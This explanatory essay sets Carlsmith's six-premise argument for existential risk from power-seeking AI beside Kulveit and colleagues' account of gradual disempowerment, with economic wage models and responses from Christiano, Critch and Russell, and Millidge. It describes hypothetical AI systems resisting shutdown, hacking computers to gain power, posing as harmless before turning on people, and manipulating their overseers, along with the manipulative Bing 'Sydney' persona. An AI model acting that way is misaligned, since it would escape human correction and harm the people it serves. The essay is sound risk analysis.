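# Gradual disempowerment through delegation and the six-premise argument about power-seeking AI

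## The six premises and the terms they use

Existential risk from artificial intelligence is the possibility that advanced AI systems cause human extinction or permanently destroy most of humanity's potential in some other way. One of the best-known arguments for taking this possibility seriously concerns power-seeking. If an AI system's goals differed from those its makers intended, money, computing resources and influence would help it reach its goals, so it would try to get them and might end up in control at its makers' expense. Bales, D'Alessandro and Kirk-Giannini (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence*, review this as one of two influential arguments for catastrophic risk from AI. Thorstad (2024), in *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, also calls it a leading ground for concern, although he criticizes the mathematical theorems that others have offered in its support.

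In 2021 Joseph Carlsmith, who worked on existential risk at the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, broke the argument about power-seeking AI into six claims so that people could disagree with it piece by piece. In 2025 Jan Kulveit and co-authors described another way for humanity to lose its influence, which they called gradual disempowerment. In their account, people and institutions hand economic, cultural and state functions to AI systems step by step, without any system having to seize power. Whether gradual disempowerment competes with Carlsmith's argument, extends it or is already part of it depends a good deal on the exact wording of his premises and how he defines their terms.

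### The argument step by step

Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, attaches the date 2070 to the whole chain. In plain words, by that year:

1. It becomes possible and financially feasible to build AI systems that are highly capable, make plans, and understand what power would do for them. He calls these APS systems.
2. There are strong incentives to build and deploy APS systems.
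3. It is much harder to build APS systems that would never seek power in unintended ways once in use than to build APS systems that would do so and yet look attractive enough to deploy.
4. Some deployed APS systems run into situations where they do seek power in unintended ways, because of problems with their objectives, and the damage is very large: collectively, say, more than one trillion dollars.
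5. Some of this power-seeking grows, in aggregate, until it permanently disempowers "~all of humanity", that is, everyone or nearly everyone.
6. This disempowerment is an existential catastrophe.

Each claim after the first is conditional on all the earlier ones. Premise 3, for example, concerns the difficulty of building safe APS systems in a world where people can build them and badly want to, and someone who thinks such a world unlikely can still think premise 3 very probable. The same goes for premise 5, which is about what happens after AI systems have already done a trillion dollars' worth of damage. The conditional form is what makes it legitimate to multiply the probabilities together:

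P(all six) = P(1) × P(2 given 1) × P(3 given 1–2) × … × P(6 given 1–5)

This holds however strongly the premises hang together, provided that each number really does take the earlier premises for granted.

Carlsmith chose 2070 to keep in mind that he, his readers or their children should live to see whether the claims come true, and he adds that the main arguments do not need any particular date. The trillion dollars (in 2021 prices) marks a scale of harm. For comparison, he puts Hurricane Katrina at about $160 billion, Chernobyl at about $770 billion, and Covid-19 in the United States alone at around $16 trillion, a figure from the economists David Cutler and Lawrence Summers. The damage is collective, so many systems could contribute to it, and premise 5 likewise does not require a single system to end up ruling the world. For premise 6 he borrows the philosopher Toby Ord's notion of an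 existential catastrophe, the destruction of humanity's long-term potential, which he loosely defines as an event that drastically lowers the value of the futures realistically open to civilisation.

The 2021 text states the premises twice, in the introduction and again next to the probabilities, with slightly different wording. In the introduction, premise 2 covers incentives to both build and deploy, while the later version has only "build". The later premise 3 adds in parentheses that the people who decide on deployment may not know which systems are dangerous. Neither change alters the argument's structure, but the word "deploy" matters to anyone interested in why people hand tasks to AI systems at all.

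### What counts as an APS system

APS stands for advanced capability, agentic planning and strategic awareness. Carlsmith's definition of each is less demanding in some respects than the phrase suggests.

A system has advanced capability if it outperforms the best humans on some set of tasks that, when done at an advanced level, give significant power in today's world. Carlsmith's examples are scientific research, engineering, hacking, persuasion, and business, military and political strategy. The system need not be good at everything, so the condition is weaker than "human-level AI" or "artificial general intelligence" as people usually mean those terms. A system may also consist of many smaller systems that together come close to fully automating the tasks. Carlsmith admits that the definition includes some systems too weak to threaten anyone. He wanted a condition that every dangerous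 system must meet, and he doubts that any capability threshold is both necessary and sufficient for danger.

Agentic planning means making and carrying out plans, in pursuit of objectives, on the basis of models of the world. AlphaGo, the Go-playing program, does this, but a thermostat does not. Writing an excellent business plan on request does not by itself make a language model an agentic planner, since the model must select its outputs *because* they promote an objective. Carlsmith does not require an explicitly represented goal, a long-term goal, or the maximisation of anything. The system only has to come close enough to planning that an observer can predict its behaviour as one would predict that of a person who has decided to travel to New York.

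A system has strategic awareness if the models it uses in planning are broad and accurate enough to represent the consequences of gaining or keeping power over people and the real-world environment. As a rough test, the system could predict about as well as a human what would happen if it had more computing power or tried to stop people from turning it off, and it would use the same understanding when it plans. AlphaGo lacks strategic awareness because its model covers only the Go board. In 2021, Carlsmith thought that existing AI systems lacked planning, strategic awareness or both.

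"Incentives" in premise 2 also has a technical sense, which covers more than direct demand for planning and awareness. If people will pay for tables, and the cheapest way to make them is out of flammable wood, then on Carlsmith's usage there are incentives to make flammable tables, even if buyers would be just as happy with fire-resistant ones. So premise 2 can be true even if nobody particularly wants a strategically aware planner, as long as the most efficient methods of building useful AI produce one.

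### Misaligned behaviour and misaligned power-seeking

"Unintended", in premises 3 and 4, means unintended by the system's designers. Carlsmith leaves this somewhat vague, but assumes that lying, stealing money, harming people and resisting the proper channels of shut-down are generally unintended. Misaligned behaviour is unintended behaviour that arises from problems with the system's objectives. Suppose a system built to make money on the stock market loses money because it misjudged a share price. Its designers did not intend the loss, but the behaviour is not misaligned, because the system was trying to do what they wanted and was bad at it. Carlsmith compares misalignment to an employee stealing from the company, as opposed to giving a bad presentation. He concedes that he has no rigorous way to tell whether a failure comes from a system's objectives or from something else.

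Under this definition, a system that faithfully does what a malicious designer wants is not misaligned, even if the results are terrible. Carlsmith distinguishes getting systems to behave as designers intend from the much wider problem of making the effects of AI good, just and fair, and most of that wider problem is outside his scope. If designers deploy a system that they think will probably seek power against their wishes, he still counts the resulting behavior as unintended, though not unforeseen, and acknowledges that this choice "isn't particularly principled".

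Much misaligned behaviour has no bearing on the fate of humanity. Carlsmith gives the example of an AI system that controls an electrical grid. Its designers intend it to supply both town A and town B, but its objectives are faulty, and in certain storms it sends electricity only to town A. This is misaligned and may badly hurt the people of town B, but the system is not trying to gain power beyond what its operators gave it, or to hold on to what it has. It would be seeking power if it hacked into other computers to work out better ways of supplying town A, or if it resisted when people tried to take the grid away from it.

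Those additions would turn the case into misaligned power-seeking, which Carlsmith defines as active efforts by an AI system to gain and maintain power in ways its designers did not intend, arising from problems with its objectives. He uses "power" to mean, roughly, whatever helps many different agents pursue many different objectives in a given environment, such as money, energy, computing resources, infrastructure and social influence. The definition excludes power that a system gains without any effort, power that it seeks because its designers wanted it to, and power that it seeks through a malfunction unconnected with its objectives.

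The instrumental convergence hypothesis links the grid case to the dangerous one. Carlsmith argues that if an APS system misbehaves by planning strategically in pursuit of problematic objectives, then by default we should expect it to seek power in unintended ways on at least some of the inputs it could receive. He reasons that power is useful for nearly any objective, and a strategically aware planner is in a position to notice this. He presents the hypothesis as empirical and grants that exceptions are conceivable. For example, a strategically aware version of the grid system might plan cleverly to favour town A but never consider plans that involve acquiring power. Training might instil this habit, since trainers will presumably penalise any power-seeking they can see. He considers this possible but delicate, because the system would have to pass over useful options that it is well placed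 to recognise.

He then defines alignment with respect to power-seeking alone, or PS-alignment, in two strengths. A system is *fully PS-aligned* if it does not engage in misaligned power-seeking in response to any input compatible with the basic physical conditions of the universe. This includes a nuclear bomb, a ten-kilometre asteroid and a bolt of lightning all hitting a bridge in Indiana in the same millisecond, but not a change in the laws of physics. "Input" means information that reaches the system through the channels its designers intended. Tampering directly with a neural network's weights therefore does not count, just as nobody expects a soldier's loyalty to survive arbitrary brain surgery. A system is *practically PS-aligned* if it does not engage in misaligned power-seeking on any of the inputs it will receive.

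If the grid controller would resist its own removal only during a storm stronger than any that ever arrives, it is practically PS-aligned but not fully PS-aligned. Full PS-alignment guarantees practical PS-alignment, and Carlsmith considers it very desirable for that reason, but premise 3 concerns only practical PS-alignment. This makes the premise harder to establish. Designers might achieve practical PS-alignment by giving a system good objectives, limiting its capabilities, controlling the circumstances it meets, or any combination of these that works. Premise 3 also depends on how hard it is to build a practically PS-aligned system compared with one that lacks this property and still looks worth deploying.

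### The probabilities

Carlsmith attaches a credence, a subjective degree of belief, to each premise on the assumption that the earlier ones hold.

| Premise | Credence | What keeps the figure from being higher |
|---|---|---|
| 1. APS systems feasible by 2070 | 65% | The pace of AI progress is hard to forecast |
| 2. Strong incentives to build them | 80% | Planning and awareness may prove less useful than they seem; collections of specialised systems might do the work |
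| 3. Safe ones much harder to build than attractive unsafe ones | 40% | Training hard against visible power-seeking may go a long way, and testing may expose many problems before deployment |
| 4. Unintended power-seeking with over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | Smaller failures should come first and prompt a response; people have strong reasons to avoid mistakes of this size |
| 5. Permanent disempowerment of ~all of humanity | 40% | A trillion dollars of damage is a long way from total loss of control |
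| 6. The disempowerment is an existential catastrophe | 95% | The future that such systems would create might have value of its own |

The product is 0.65 × 0.80 × 0.40 × 0.65 × 0.40 × 0.95, or a little over 0.051, which he reports as about 5%. He would add perhaps a percentage point or two for power-seeking scenarios that do not strictly fit the premises. In May 2022 he added a note to the report raising his overall estimate to more than 10%. The note does not revise the figures for the separate premises, so their product is still about 5%.

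He asks readers to treat all of this as tentative, and his own checks support that caution. Low-end and high-end guesses for each premise give results from about 1% to about 40%. His central estimate moved between 1% and 10% depending on his mood and on which considerations he had in mind. He also worries that splitting the argument into premises may make the answer too low. People may not fully imagine that the earlier premises have come true, and so underestimate the later ones. And if people are generally reluctant to assign very high probabilities, each additional premise lowers the total.

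As a partial check, Carlsmith restated the argument with three premises instead of six. They are that APS systems become feasible (65%), that safe ones are much harder to build than unsafe but attractive ones (35%), and that the unsafe ones, once deployed, disempower humans on a scale that amounts to existential catastrophe (20%). The result is again about 5%. The 35% is lower than the 40% in the table because the shorter version does not assume strong incentives, and without them he expects fewer unsafe systems to look worth deploying. He did not think the check removed much of the possible bias, since he was already used to thinking in terms of the six premises.

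### The shorter version

In March 2023, Carlsmith (2023), in *[Linkpost] Shorter version of report on existential risk from power-seeking AI*, announced "Existential Risk from Power-Seeking AI", a version of his report less than half as long as the original. He wrote it for *Essays on Longtermism*, a collection on the ethics of the very long-term future that Greaves, Barrett and Thorstad published in 2025.

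The shorter version keeps the line of argument. In the conclusion, Carlsmith again moves from feasibility to incentives, to the difficulty of preventing unintended power-seeking, to deployment regardless, and then to the failure of attempts to contain the problem. The headline estimate is now more than 10%, a figure that appears in the original as an author's note beside the old 5%. In the conclusion, the estimate covers his own lifetime instead of the period to 2070. It is also for a slightly different event, that he lives to see the human species "permanently and involuntarily disempowered" by AI systems no longer under human control. That event corresponds to premise 5. The conclusion does not include premise 6, the judgement that such a loss is an existential catastrophe, as a separate step. Carlsmith had given premise 6 a credence of 95%, so omitting it changes the estimate little, though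 it would matter more to someone who doubted that losing power is always a catastrophe.

### What the argument leaves out

Carlsmith presents his six premises as only one version of the worry about AI. He focuses on power-seeking because he thinks harm from a system that does not try to gain or keep power is easier to notice and contain. His overall risk estimate explicitly excludes scenarios in which AI systems empower human actors in the wrong ways and forms of misalignment that lead to existential catastrophe without power-seeking.

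Even for power-seeking AI, he describes the product of the six credences as a lower bound because it misses some scenarios. Someone might accidentally release a dangerous APS system that nobody found attractive to deploy, in which case premise 3 could be false. Researchers might build such systems out of scientific curiosity, without the strong incentives described in premise 2. Systems that lack one of the three APS properties might also seek power, in which case premise 1 need not be true.

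Each of these is a *gap*: a course of events that ends in existential catastrophe from AI although at least one of premises 1 to 5 is false. The definition leaves out premise 6 because that premise is the claim that the outcome is a catastrophe. If only premise 6 were false, humanity would have lost its power, but there would be no catastrophe for the argument to miss. Some gaps are trivial. If APS systems only became feasible after 2070, a takeover in 2085 that otherwise fitted Carlsmith's description would falsify premise 1, but the only lesson would be that he had to pick some year. The same applies to a takeover that went so smoothly that the power-seeking did only half a trillion dollars of damage beforehand. A gap is interesting when a premise fails for a reason related to how the catastrophe comes about.

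The argument is valid despite the gap. If all six premises are true, an existential catastrophe occurs, even if one could also happen in other ways. It would be unfair to accuse Carlsmith of overlooking those, since he never claimed to have covered them all.

Because the argument has gaps, finding that a premise is false, for example because safe APS systems proved easy to build, would not show that the danger from AI had passed. Carlsmith does say that he would feel much less worried, at least for the next half-century, if he learned that one or more of the premises were false. That is a separate judgement about how much probability lies in the gaps, and he does not derive it from the argument. A critic who thinks humanity could well lose its influence through ordinary delegation can accept all six credences and still reject that judgement.

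## How handing work to AI could cost people their influence

A company that lets software choose its suppliers is delegating a decision that it was entitled to make itself, and so is a ministry that has a language model draft its regulations. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, posted in January 2025, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues argue that choices like these could add up to an irreversible loss of human influence over the economy, culture and states, even if no AI system ever schemes to gain power. The International Conference on Machine Learning published a version in July as a position paper, *Position: Humanity Faces Existential Risk from Gradual Disempowerment*.

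### The six claims

Like Carlsmith, Kulveit and his co-authors break their argument into six claims. In plain words:

1. People take part in large societal systems such as governments and markets, and these systems mostly produce what people want. Nothing guarantees that they will continue to do so.
2. Two things keep the systems in line with human wishes. People steer them on purpose, for instance by voting and by choosing what to buy, and the systems need human labour and thought in order to work at all.
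3. If the systems come to rely less on people, both of these weaken, and what the systems produce may drift away from what people want.
4. Where the systems already reward outcomes that are bad for people, AI systems may chase the rewards more effectively than humans do, and the drift gets worse.
5. The systems depend on one another, so drift in one can worsen drift in the others.
6. If the systems drift far enough, and especially if they drift together, people will probably become disempowered, that is, unable to command resources or influence outcomes. They might eventually be unable even to feed and protect themselves, and this would be an existential catastrophe.

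The claims do not form a chain of conditional probabilities like Carlsmith's. Claims 3 and 4, for example, describe separate sources of drift. Claim 3 depends on AI replacing people, but claim 4 could come true even while everyone still had a job, if people used AI to make, say, more addictive entertainment.

Kulveit and colleagues use "alignment" for how well any system, whether an AI, a state or a market, satisfies what humans want. This is much broader than Carlsmith's alignment with respect to power-seeking. The deliberate steering in claim 2 is *explicit* alignment. The rest is *implicit* alignment, which arises because institutions need people. A government that lets its population starve will soon have trouble collecting taxes and filling its army, whether or not it holds elections.

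Kulveit and colleagues think implicit alignment matters more, and that people underrate it because they have never lived without it. They point out that states and economies have done abhorrent things, including genocide, even while depending on people. But they argue that this dependence set a limit, because people kept some influence and systems that failed to support basic human needs eventually collapsed. The effect of implicit alignment is hard to measure because we can study how bad things got within that limit, but have no historical case of a society without it.

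### The economy

Human wants and abilities drive most of today's economy. Consumer spending makes up about 70% of US GDP, and pay for labour has stayed at around 60% of GDP for over a century. Kulveit and colleagues give the example of a cup of coffee. Farmers, agricultural scientists, logistics workers and baristas, most of them working for their own benefit, make it available to anyone with a little money, and most people have a little money because somebody pays them to work.

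When earlier machines took over particular tasks, people moved on to others. A calculator does arithmetic, but a person still has to know which calculation to do, and AI might do both. Following the economists Anton Korinek and Joseph Stiglitz, Kulveit and colleagues argue that if machines become better at almost all cognitive work, people may have nothing more sophisticated to move on to. Money would then no longer go mainly to workers. Unless governments redistributed it on an unprecedented scale, households would have less to spend and less influence over what firms produce.

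AI systems would also make more decisions, from hiring and investment to product recommendations. People would find it harder to steer the economy deliberately. A strike puts little pressure on an employer who can run the plant without the strikers, and a harmful industry can use AI to do the jobs that people refuse to take.

Kulveit and colleagues describe four pressures on firms to delegate:

- A firm that insists on close human oversight may decide more slowly and worse than its competitors, and lose to them.
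- It takes years to train a human expert, and nobody can copy one. A firm can copy an AI system for the price of the computing power and run it around the clock, so investors will prefer businesses that grow this way.
- Employers of people must deal with minimum wages, safety rules, social security contributions and income tax, and few comparable rules apply to AI systems.
- If people expect AI to take over a kind of work, they have less reason to train for it and firms have less reason to train them. There are then fewer skilled people, which makes automation more necessary. Kulveit and colleagues call this anticipatory disinvestment.

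These pressures could reduce people's influence even if nobody wants that to happen. The arguments for them are based on incentives and don't measure how much authority firms have actually handed over.

Kulveit and colleagues plot what might happen to wages in a simple model where the fraction of tasks that machines cannot do falls to zero in a fixed time. Wages rise for a while, then collapse before automation is complete. Simulations in Korinek and Suh's *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (2024) inspired the figure. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, here means AI that can perform every task humans can.

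It may seem odd that wages should collapse while some work still needs people. In Korinek and Suh's model, all work consists of small tasks that differ in complexity. Machines can do every task below a certain level of complexity, and this frontier rises over time. Output is

Y = A [ ∫ y(i)^((σ−1)/σ) dΦ(i) ]^(σ/(σ−1)), with σ < 1

Here y(i) is how much of task i the economy performs, Φ(i) is the fraction of tasks with complexity up to i, and A measures general productivity. The condition σ < 1 means the tasks complement one another, so doing a lot of one task cannot easily make up for neglecting another. Either capital or labour can do the tasks below the frontier, but only labour can do those above it.

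While machines can do few tasks, human work is the bottleneck and pays well. As machines become able to do more, the same workers crowd into the shrinking set of tasks that only people can do. Eventually there are more workers than those tasks need, and some go back to tasks that machines can also do. An extra worker is then worth no more than the capital that could do the same job, and wages fall to match. In the model, this happens when machines can do a fraction K/(K + L) of all tasks, where K is the amount of capital and L the amount of labour, measured in units that do equal work.

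To illustrate the size of the effect, suppose there are three units of capital for every unit of labour, σ is one half, and the amount of capital stays fixed. These numbers do not come from Korinek and Suh. Wages and output are relative to an economy without automation.

| Tasks machines can do | Wage | Output | Wages as a share of output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.00 | 1.00 | 100% |
| 50% | 2.25 | 3.00 | 75% |
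| 70% | 1.40 | 3.95 | 36% |
| 75% or more | 1.00 | 4.00 | 25% |

Workers gain a lot during the first half of automation, then lose all of those gains. When machines can do three-quarters of the tasks, output has quadrupled and a quarter of the tasks still need a person, but the wage has fallen back to its original level.

If firms keep investing, capital grows and the collapse comes later. With nine units of capital per unit of labour, wages would collapse when 90% of tasks are automated instead of 75%. Korinek and Suh therefore describe wages as the outcome of a race between automation and capital accumulation, which either can win. In their business-as-usual scenario, machines take over a constant fraction of the remaining tasks in each period, so some tasks always remain, and wages rise forever. In two other scenarios, full automation arrives in 20 years or in five, and the economy grows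 about ten times faster than under business as usual, but wages collapse. In the five-year scenario the collapse starts in year 3, according to a summary by Korinek (2024), in *Economic Policy Challenges for the Age of AI*. In a fourth scenario, a burst of automation makes wages collapse, but a long tail of difficult tasks remains, and wages recover once capital has caught up.

The figure in *Gradual Disempowerment* shows what happens if machines end up doing everything. Korinek and Suh give a reason to take that case seriously. The human brain has finite computing capacity, so there may be an upper limit to how complex human tasks are, though they do not claim to know that there is one.

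Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two degrees of disempowerment. In *relative* disempowerment, people stay wealthy and might get wealthier, through capital ownership, government transfers or a basic income, but their share of economic influence shrinks. GDP grows quickly, but a growing share of it goes to things like computing infrastructure built for purposes unrelated to people. In *absolute* disempowerment, people struggle to meet their basic needs. AI systems might outbid them for land, energy and raw materials, or suppliers might stop providing goods that only humans need, though entertainment could still be cheap and abundant. Kulveit and colleagues compare these people to cattle on an industrial farm, which neither understand nor influence the system that feeds and houses them.

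### Culture

Kulveit and colleagues use "culture" to mean beliefs, practices, values, art and media, and they study it as evolutionary anthropologists do. Recipes, songs, religions and conspiracy theories are variants that compete for a place in people's minds, and until now they have all needed human hosts. Useful variants tended to spread because they helped the communities that adopted them. There was also a limit to how harmful a variant could get, since a belief that ruins its community tends to disappear with it. This limit works without anyone intending it, though people also steer culture on purpose through schools, criticism and content moderation.

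AI could replace people at each step. It can write the stories, choose who sees them, discuss them and, increasingly, be the audience. Several things push people towards accepting this. Few people have access to someone who is endlessly patient and affectionate, but companies can make AI systems that seem to be. AI-made songs and pictures are cheap and can suit one person's taste exactly. Once enough of public life runs through AI systems, avoiding them puts people at a disadvantage, much as going to court without a lawyer does. Societies also took time to learn how to handle spam and online radicalization, and AI may create new dangers faster than they can adapt.

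Culture might then drift because selection no longer favours variants that are good for people. Variants could instead spread because AI systems can easily process and reproduce them. Kulveit and colleagues see an early sign of this in "Sydney", a volatile and sometimes manipulative personality that surfaced in Microsoft's Bing Chat in early 2023. Users posted their conversations with it and newspapers wrote about it, so it entered the text on which companies train later models. People can get Sydney-like behaviour from other companies' models with a few lines of prompting. The case shows how such a pattern can persist, but it is weak evidence of lost control. Kulveit and colleagues say that the harm was small and that companies now usually adjust their public models to prevent the pattern.

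Even if people remained the audience, AI systems could quickly test huge numbers of messages and find those that best exploit human weaknesses. This might lead to more addictive content and more extreme ideologies.

Relative disempowerment in culture could look like a golden age. People would enjoy a great deal of AI-made culture but have little say in how it develops. Kulveit and colleagues compare this to the situation of many Indigenous peoples in North America, whose artists have better tools and wider distribution than ever while their cultures remain marginal in the states where they live. In absolute disempowerment, culture becomes incomprehensible or harmful to humans. An ideology hostile to people could flourish, since it would no longer depend on many healthy people to sustain it.

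The cultural part of the argument is harder to test than the economic part, partly because culture shapes what people want. If people's tastes change along with what AI systems produce, they may be satisfied with the result. Kulveit and colleagues acknowledge this difficulty and reply that one can still ask how a cultural pattern affects people's welfare. But this changes their standard, since they define alignment by what people want.

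### States

All governments, elected or not, need people to pay taxes, serve in the army and the police, and staff offices and courts. Even dictators depend at least on the people who run their security services. Kulveit and colleagues draw on the sociologist Charles Tilly, who argued that depending on their citizens pushed states to become more inclusive. Governments that needed skilled workers and motivated soldiers had reason to build schools and extend political rights.

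They look at three of these ties. If AI systems do most of the work, governments will get much of their revenue from AI profits, and it will matter less to them whether citizens are educated and productive. If machines do the policing and fighting, fewer soldiers will be in a position to refuse to fire on a crowd, and a government with good enough surveillance could stop a protest before it started. If AI systems draft laws, interpret them and perhaps decide cases, fewer officials will be able to use discretion, and the law may become so complicated that people can only deal with it by using more AI.

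The closest existing parallel is the *rentier state*, which gets most of its income from outside sources, typically oil, instead of from taxing its citizens (Kulveit and colleagues cite a 1987 book on the subject by Hazem Beblawi and Giacomo Luciani). People who pay little tax are less engaged in politics, and the government can use its money to keep the army and the elite loyal. A state funded mainly by AI profits might become similarly indifferent to its citizens.

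The comparison supports the argument about taxes better than the rest of it. An oil state still needs human soldiers, police and officials, so it doesn't directly show what would happen in a state that could do without them. If governments already become less responsive when they stop depending on their citizens' taxes, losing all three ties could be considerably worse, but this is an inference.

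Governments have their own reasons to delegate. Countries that rely on people for defence and economic planning could fall behind rivals that use AI. AI administrators may be cheaper than human ones in the long run, never stop working and apply the rules consistently. If their makers can control them, they also would not take bribes, build their own power base or object on grounds of conscience. Rulers who mainly want stability may find such administrators especially attractive.

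In the relative version, the state is efficient and may seem kind. Crime falls, public services improve, and people vote as before, but politicians ask AI systems what laws to pass and how to write them, and oversight boards cannot understand what they are supposed to oversee. In the absolute version, the state pursues its own survival and treats people as a nuisance or a threat. Absolute disempowerment here means losing basic freedom and autonomy, while in the economy it means being unable to get food or housing, and a person could suffer either one without the other.

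### How trouble in one system spreads

States regulate markets, and public opinion restrains states, but Kulveit and colleagues give three reasons to doubt that these checks between systems would be enough.

The ways one system influences another work equally well for good and bad purposes. Tobacco companies spent decades using their money to shape government policy and popular attitudes. If AI-run companies came to hold most of the wealth, they could do the same on a larger scale.

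Using one system to repair another can also move the problem into the system doing the repairing. Suppose AI has taken most jobs, and the government taxes AI companies to pay everyone an income. People can buy what they need again, but they now depend on the government's payments, and the government depends less on their taxes. The state has gained leverage over its citizens just when it has less reason to listen to them. Similarly, if people asked the state to protect them from harmful AI-driven culture, they would be giving it power over what they read and say. Giving voters more power over the state instead would leave it more exposed to the effects of AI-made culture on voters.

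Finally, similar incentives affect all three systems at once. Companies want less regulation of AI, states want to stay ahead of other states, and some people want AI companions without the stigma. None of this requires a conspiracy, and it may leave people with no healthy system to rely on.

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that all of this feedback runs in one direction. He argues that *Gradual Disempowerment* describes a society sliding towards catastrophe without serious opposition, but that societies have usually behaved differently, because people interpret what is happening to them, organise and fight back. He therefore expects the process to branch or reverse, and he thinks that the expectation of very advanced AI could cause major social upheaval before any such AI arrived.

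This is a fair criticism of how Kulveit and colleagues tell the story, but it does not quite refute the argument. They use the example of redistribution to show how a reasonable attempt at resistance could backfire, and they argue that countries that hold back may lose ground to those that do not. But they do not explain when resistance would succeed, which one needs to know to say how likely the outcome is. Jedlička's historical analogies do not explain this either, and he offers them mainly as heuristics.

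### Earlier versions of the idea

The worry is older than the name "gradual disempowerment". In *What failure looks like* (2019), the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano described two ways AI could go badly without the sudden takeover that people usually imagine. He called one of them "going out with a whimper". In this scenario, machine learning makes it easier to achieve whatever people can measure, such as profits, reported crime or stated satisfaction. These are decent stand-ins for what people care about at first, but later they stop being so. Police forces, for example, might reduce the number of complaints by suppressing them. People vaguely sense that something is wrong, but they are getting richer, and there may never be a moment when everyone agrees that things have gone badly.

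In Christiano's other scenario, "going out with a bang", training happens to produce systems that seek influence. They make themselves useful and look harmless until, perhaps during a war or a natural disaster, many of them fail or turn against people at once. This is much closer to Carlsmith's argument. Christiano presented both scenarios as what happens if people fail to build AI systems that try to do what their users want, whereas Kulveit and colleagues think their scenario could unfold even if each system followed its instructions.

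One commenter on Christiano's post thought that descriptions of gradual scenarios mislead readers into imagining a future without robot armies. In the commenter's view, any effective army would by then consist of machines, so AI systems whose aims conflicted with people's could take what they wanted by force. A slow loss of influence may therefore leave people exposed to a quick and violent one.

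*TASRA* (Critch and Russell, 2023), a classification of large-scale risks from AI, includes a fictional story about a "production web". Companies adopt software that helps managers, then software that replaces them, and firms that keep humans in charge cannot match the prices of those that do not. Automated firms in materials, construction, utilities, freight and manufacturing start trading mostly with each other because deals close faster that way. Life improves almost everywhere for some time. Eventually the web can run without any human workers, and the companies no longer have a business reason to look after people. The companies use up farmland, drinking water and even oxygen, and by then they are too entrenched for people to shut them down easily.

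Kulveit and colleagues say that this category of risk matches theirs. Critch and Russell's production web story adds a specific condition for the loss of implicit alignment, which is that machines must supply everything that machines need. Until that happens, people keep some leverage because the companies still need something from them. The story is an illustration, and they do not say how close any real industry is to meeting this condition.

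*Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) contrasts "decisive" risks, in which advanced AI causes one abrupt catastrophe, with "accumulative" ones. In the accumulative kind, many smaller harms such as manipulation, disinformation, surveillance and economic disruption gradually weaken society's institutions, until a modest shock sets off a collapse from which civilisation cannot recover. Gradual disempowerment is also slow, but in its relative version nothing need ever break down, and many institutions might work better than they do today.

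### Could people keep their influence through work, capital or transfers?

The economic step needs more than a fall in wages. People would also have to lose their influence by every other route.

One reply is that there should always be jobs for people. According to the principle of comparative advantage, you can gain by trading even with someone who is worse than you at everything. If an AI system is a hundred times better than a person at research and twice as good at gardening, its time is better spent on research, and the person can do the gardening.

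Comparative advantage implies that people will have some job at some wage, but the wage may not be enough to live on. Korinek and Suh's model is consistent with this, since it contains no unemployment even after wages have collapsed. A gardener cannot earn more than it costs to have a machine do the same gardening, which may be very little if machines are plentiful. A scarcity of machines would protect workers. But if minerals or other fixed resources ran short instead, Korinek and Suh find that growth would stall and the outlook for wages would get worse.

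Korinek and Suh also consider reserving some jobs for people even though machines could do them, such as those of priests and judges, which they call "nostalgic jobs". With enough of these jobs, wages can keep growing after full automation becomes possible. If lawmakers and soldiers were included, the state would also still depend on people, a dependence that Kulveit and colleagues fear losing. But Korinek and Suh find that slowing automation means giving up a growing fraction of output, and Kulveit and colleagues expect people to try harder to get around a restriction the more value it sacrifices.

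Another common reply is that people will own the machines. Paul Christiano's post on machine intelligence and capital argues that once machines can do the thinking, value will lie in machines, land, natural resources and ideas, which people can own and control in a way they cannot own and control workers. Astral Codex Ten's *It's Still Easier To Imagine The End Of The World* summarises an argument that ownership shares would then stay fixed. Everyone would have access to about equally good AI investment advice, so everyone would earn the same return and their wealth would grow at the same rate. The argument started as a warning about permanent inequality between people, but it sounds reassuring for humanity as a whole, because if people own everything now and their wealth keeps pace with the economy, they will continue to own everything.

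In *Capital Ownership Will Not Prevent Human Disempowerment* (2024), Beren Millidge argues that owning capital would not keep humans from losing their influence, and Kulveit and colleagues cite his essay on this point. He compares humanity to the aristocracy before the Industrial Revolution, who controlled politics and owned most of the land, which was then most of the capital. Within 100 to 200 years they had become minor players, in many countries without any violence. Millidge thinks several things went wrong for them that could go wrong again.

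Factories and railways offered much higher returns than farmland, but landowners did not automatically come to own this new kind of capital. In theory, owners could avoid this problem by investing across the whole economy, but in practice most growth goes to new firms that outsiders cannot easily invest in. Owners also cannot capture all the value that others create with their capital. Feudal landlords came close because they knew roughly what a field would yield and could set the rent accordingly. Nobody knows what a new industry will yield, so some of the gains would go to the AI systems running it, which could reinvest them.

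Millidge then argues that even a small leak of value to newcomers eventually reduces the original owners' share to almost nothing. If newcomers get 1% of the value in each round of growth, the original owners' share shrinks geometrically. It would halve in about 69 rounds if new capital replaced the entire stock each time. But if existing owners keep what they have and newcomers take only 1% of what the economy adds, the original owners' share falls by just half a percent each time the economy doubles. It would take almost 140 doublings to halve, which is an implausible amount of growth. With a 50% leak, their share falls by a quarter at each doubling and is below 6% after ten. Millidge believes that incumbents today probably capture less than half of the value, so his conclusion may well be right, but it depends on a large leak continuing.

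It also depends on who the newcomers are. The industrialists who displaced the aristocrats were people. For humanity to lose its share, AI systems would need to own property, or at least control it for their own purposes. Millidge sees little direct economic incentive to build AI agents that are independent of human wishes. He thinks they are more likely to arise through mistakes, hostile people, or a gradual increase in autonomy. Without such agents, the leak he describes would go to other people.

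His last reason is the most convincing, because it does not depend on AI systems owning anything. Shareholders have little control over the companies they own, since managers know far more about the business and care more about any one decision. If AI systems ran the companies, the gap in knowledge would be far larger, and people might lose practical control long before they lost ownership. Christiano described something similar in 2019, with investors who try to use their profits to affect the world and advisors who manipulate them into thinking they have succeeded.

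Millidge also posted the essay as *Capital ownership will not prevent human disempowerment* on the forum LessWrong, where some readers disputed its historical claims. One pointed out that the heirs of the European nobility are still very rich on average. Others replied that this counts only the families that survived, and that most of the old landowning class did not. Even if the first reader is right, the heirs kept their money but lost their hold on politics, which is roughly what relative disempowerment means. Another reader thought that people would keep most of the capital if they had AI systems that were both competitive and strongly aligned with them, since these would close the gap in knowledge.

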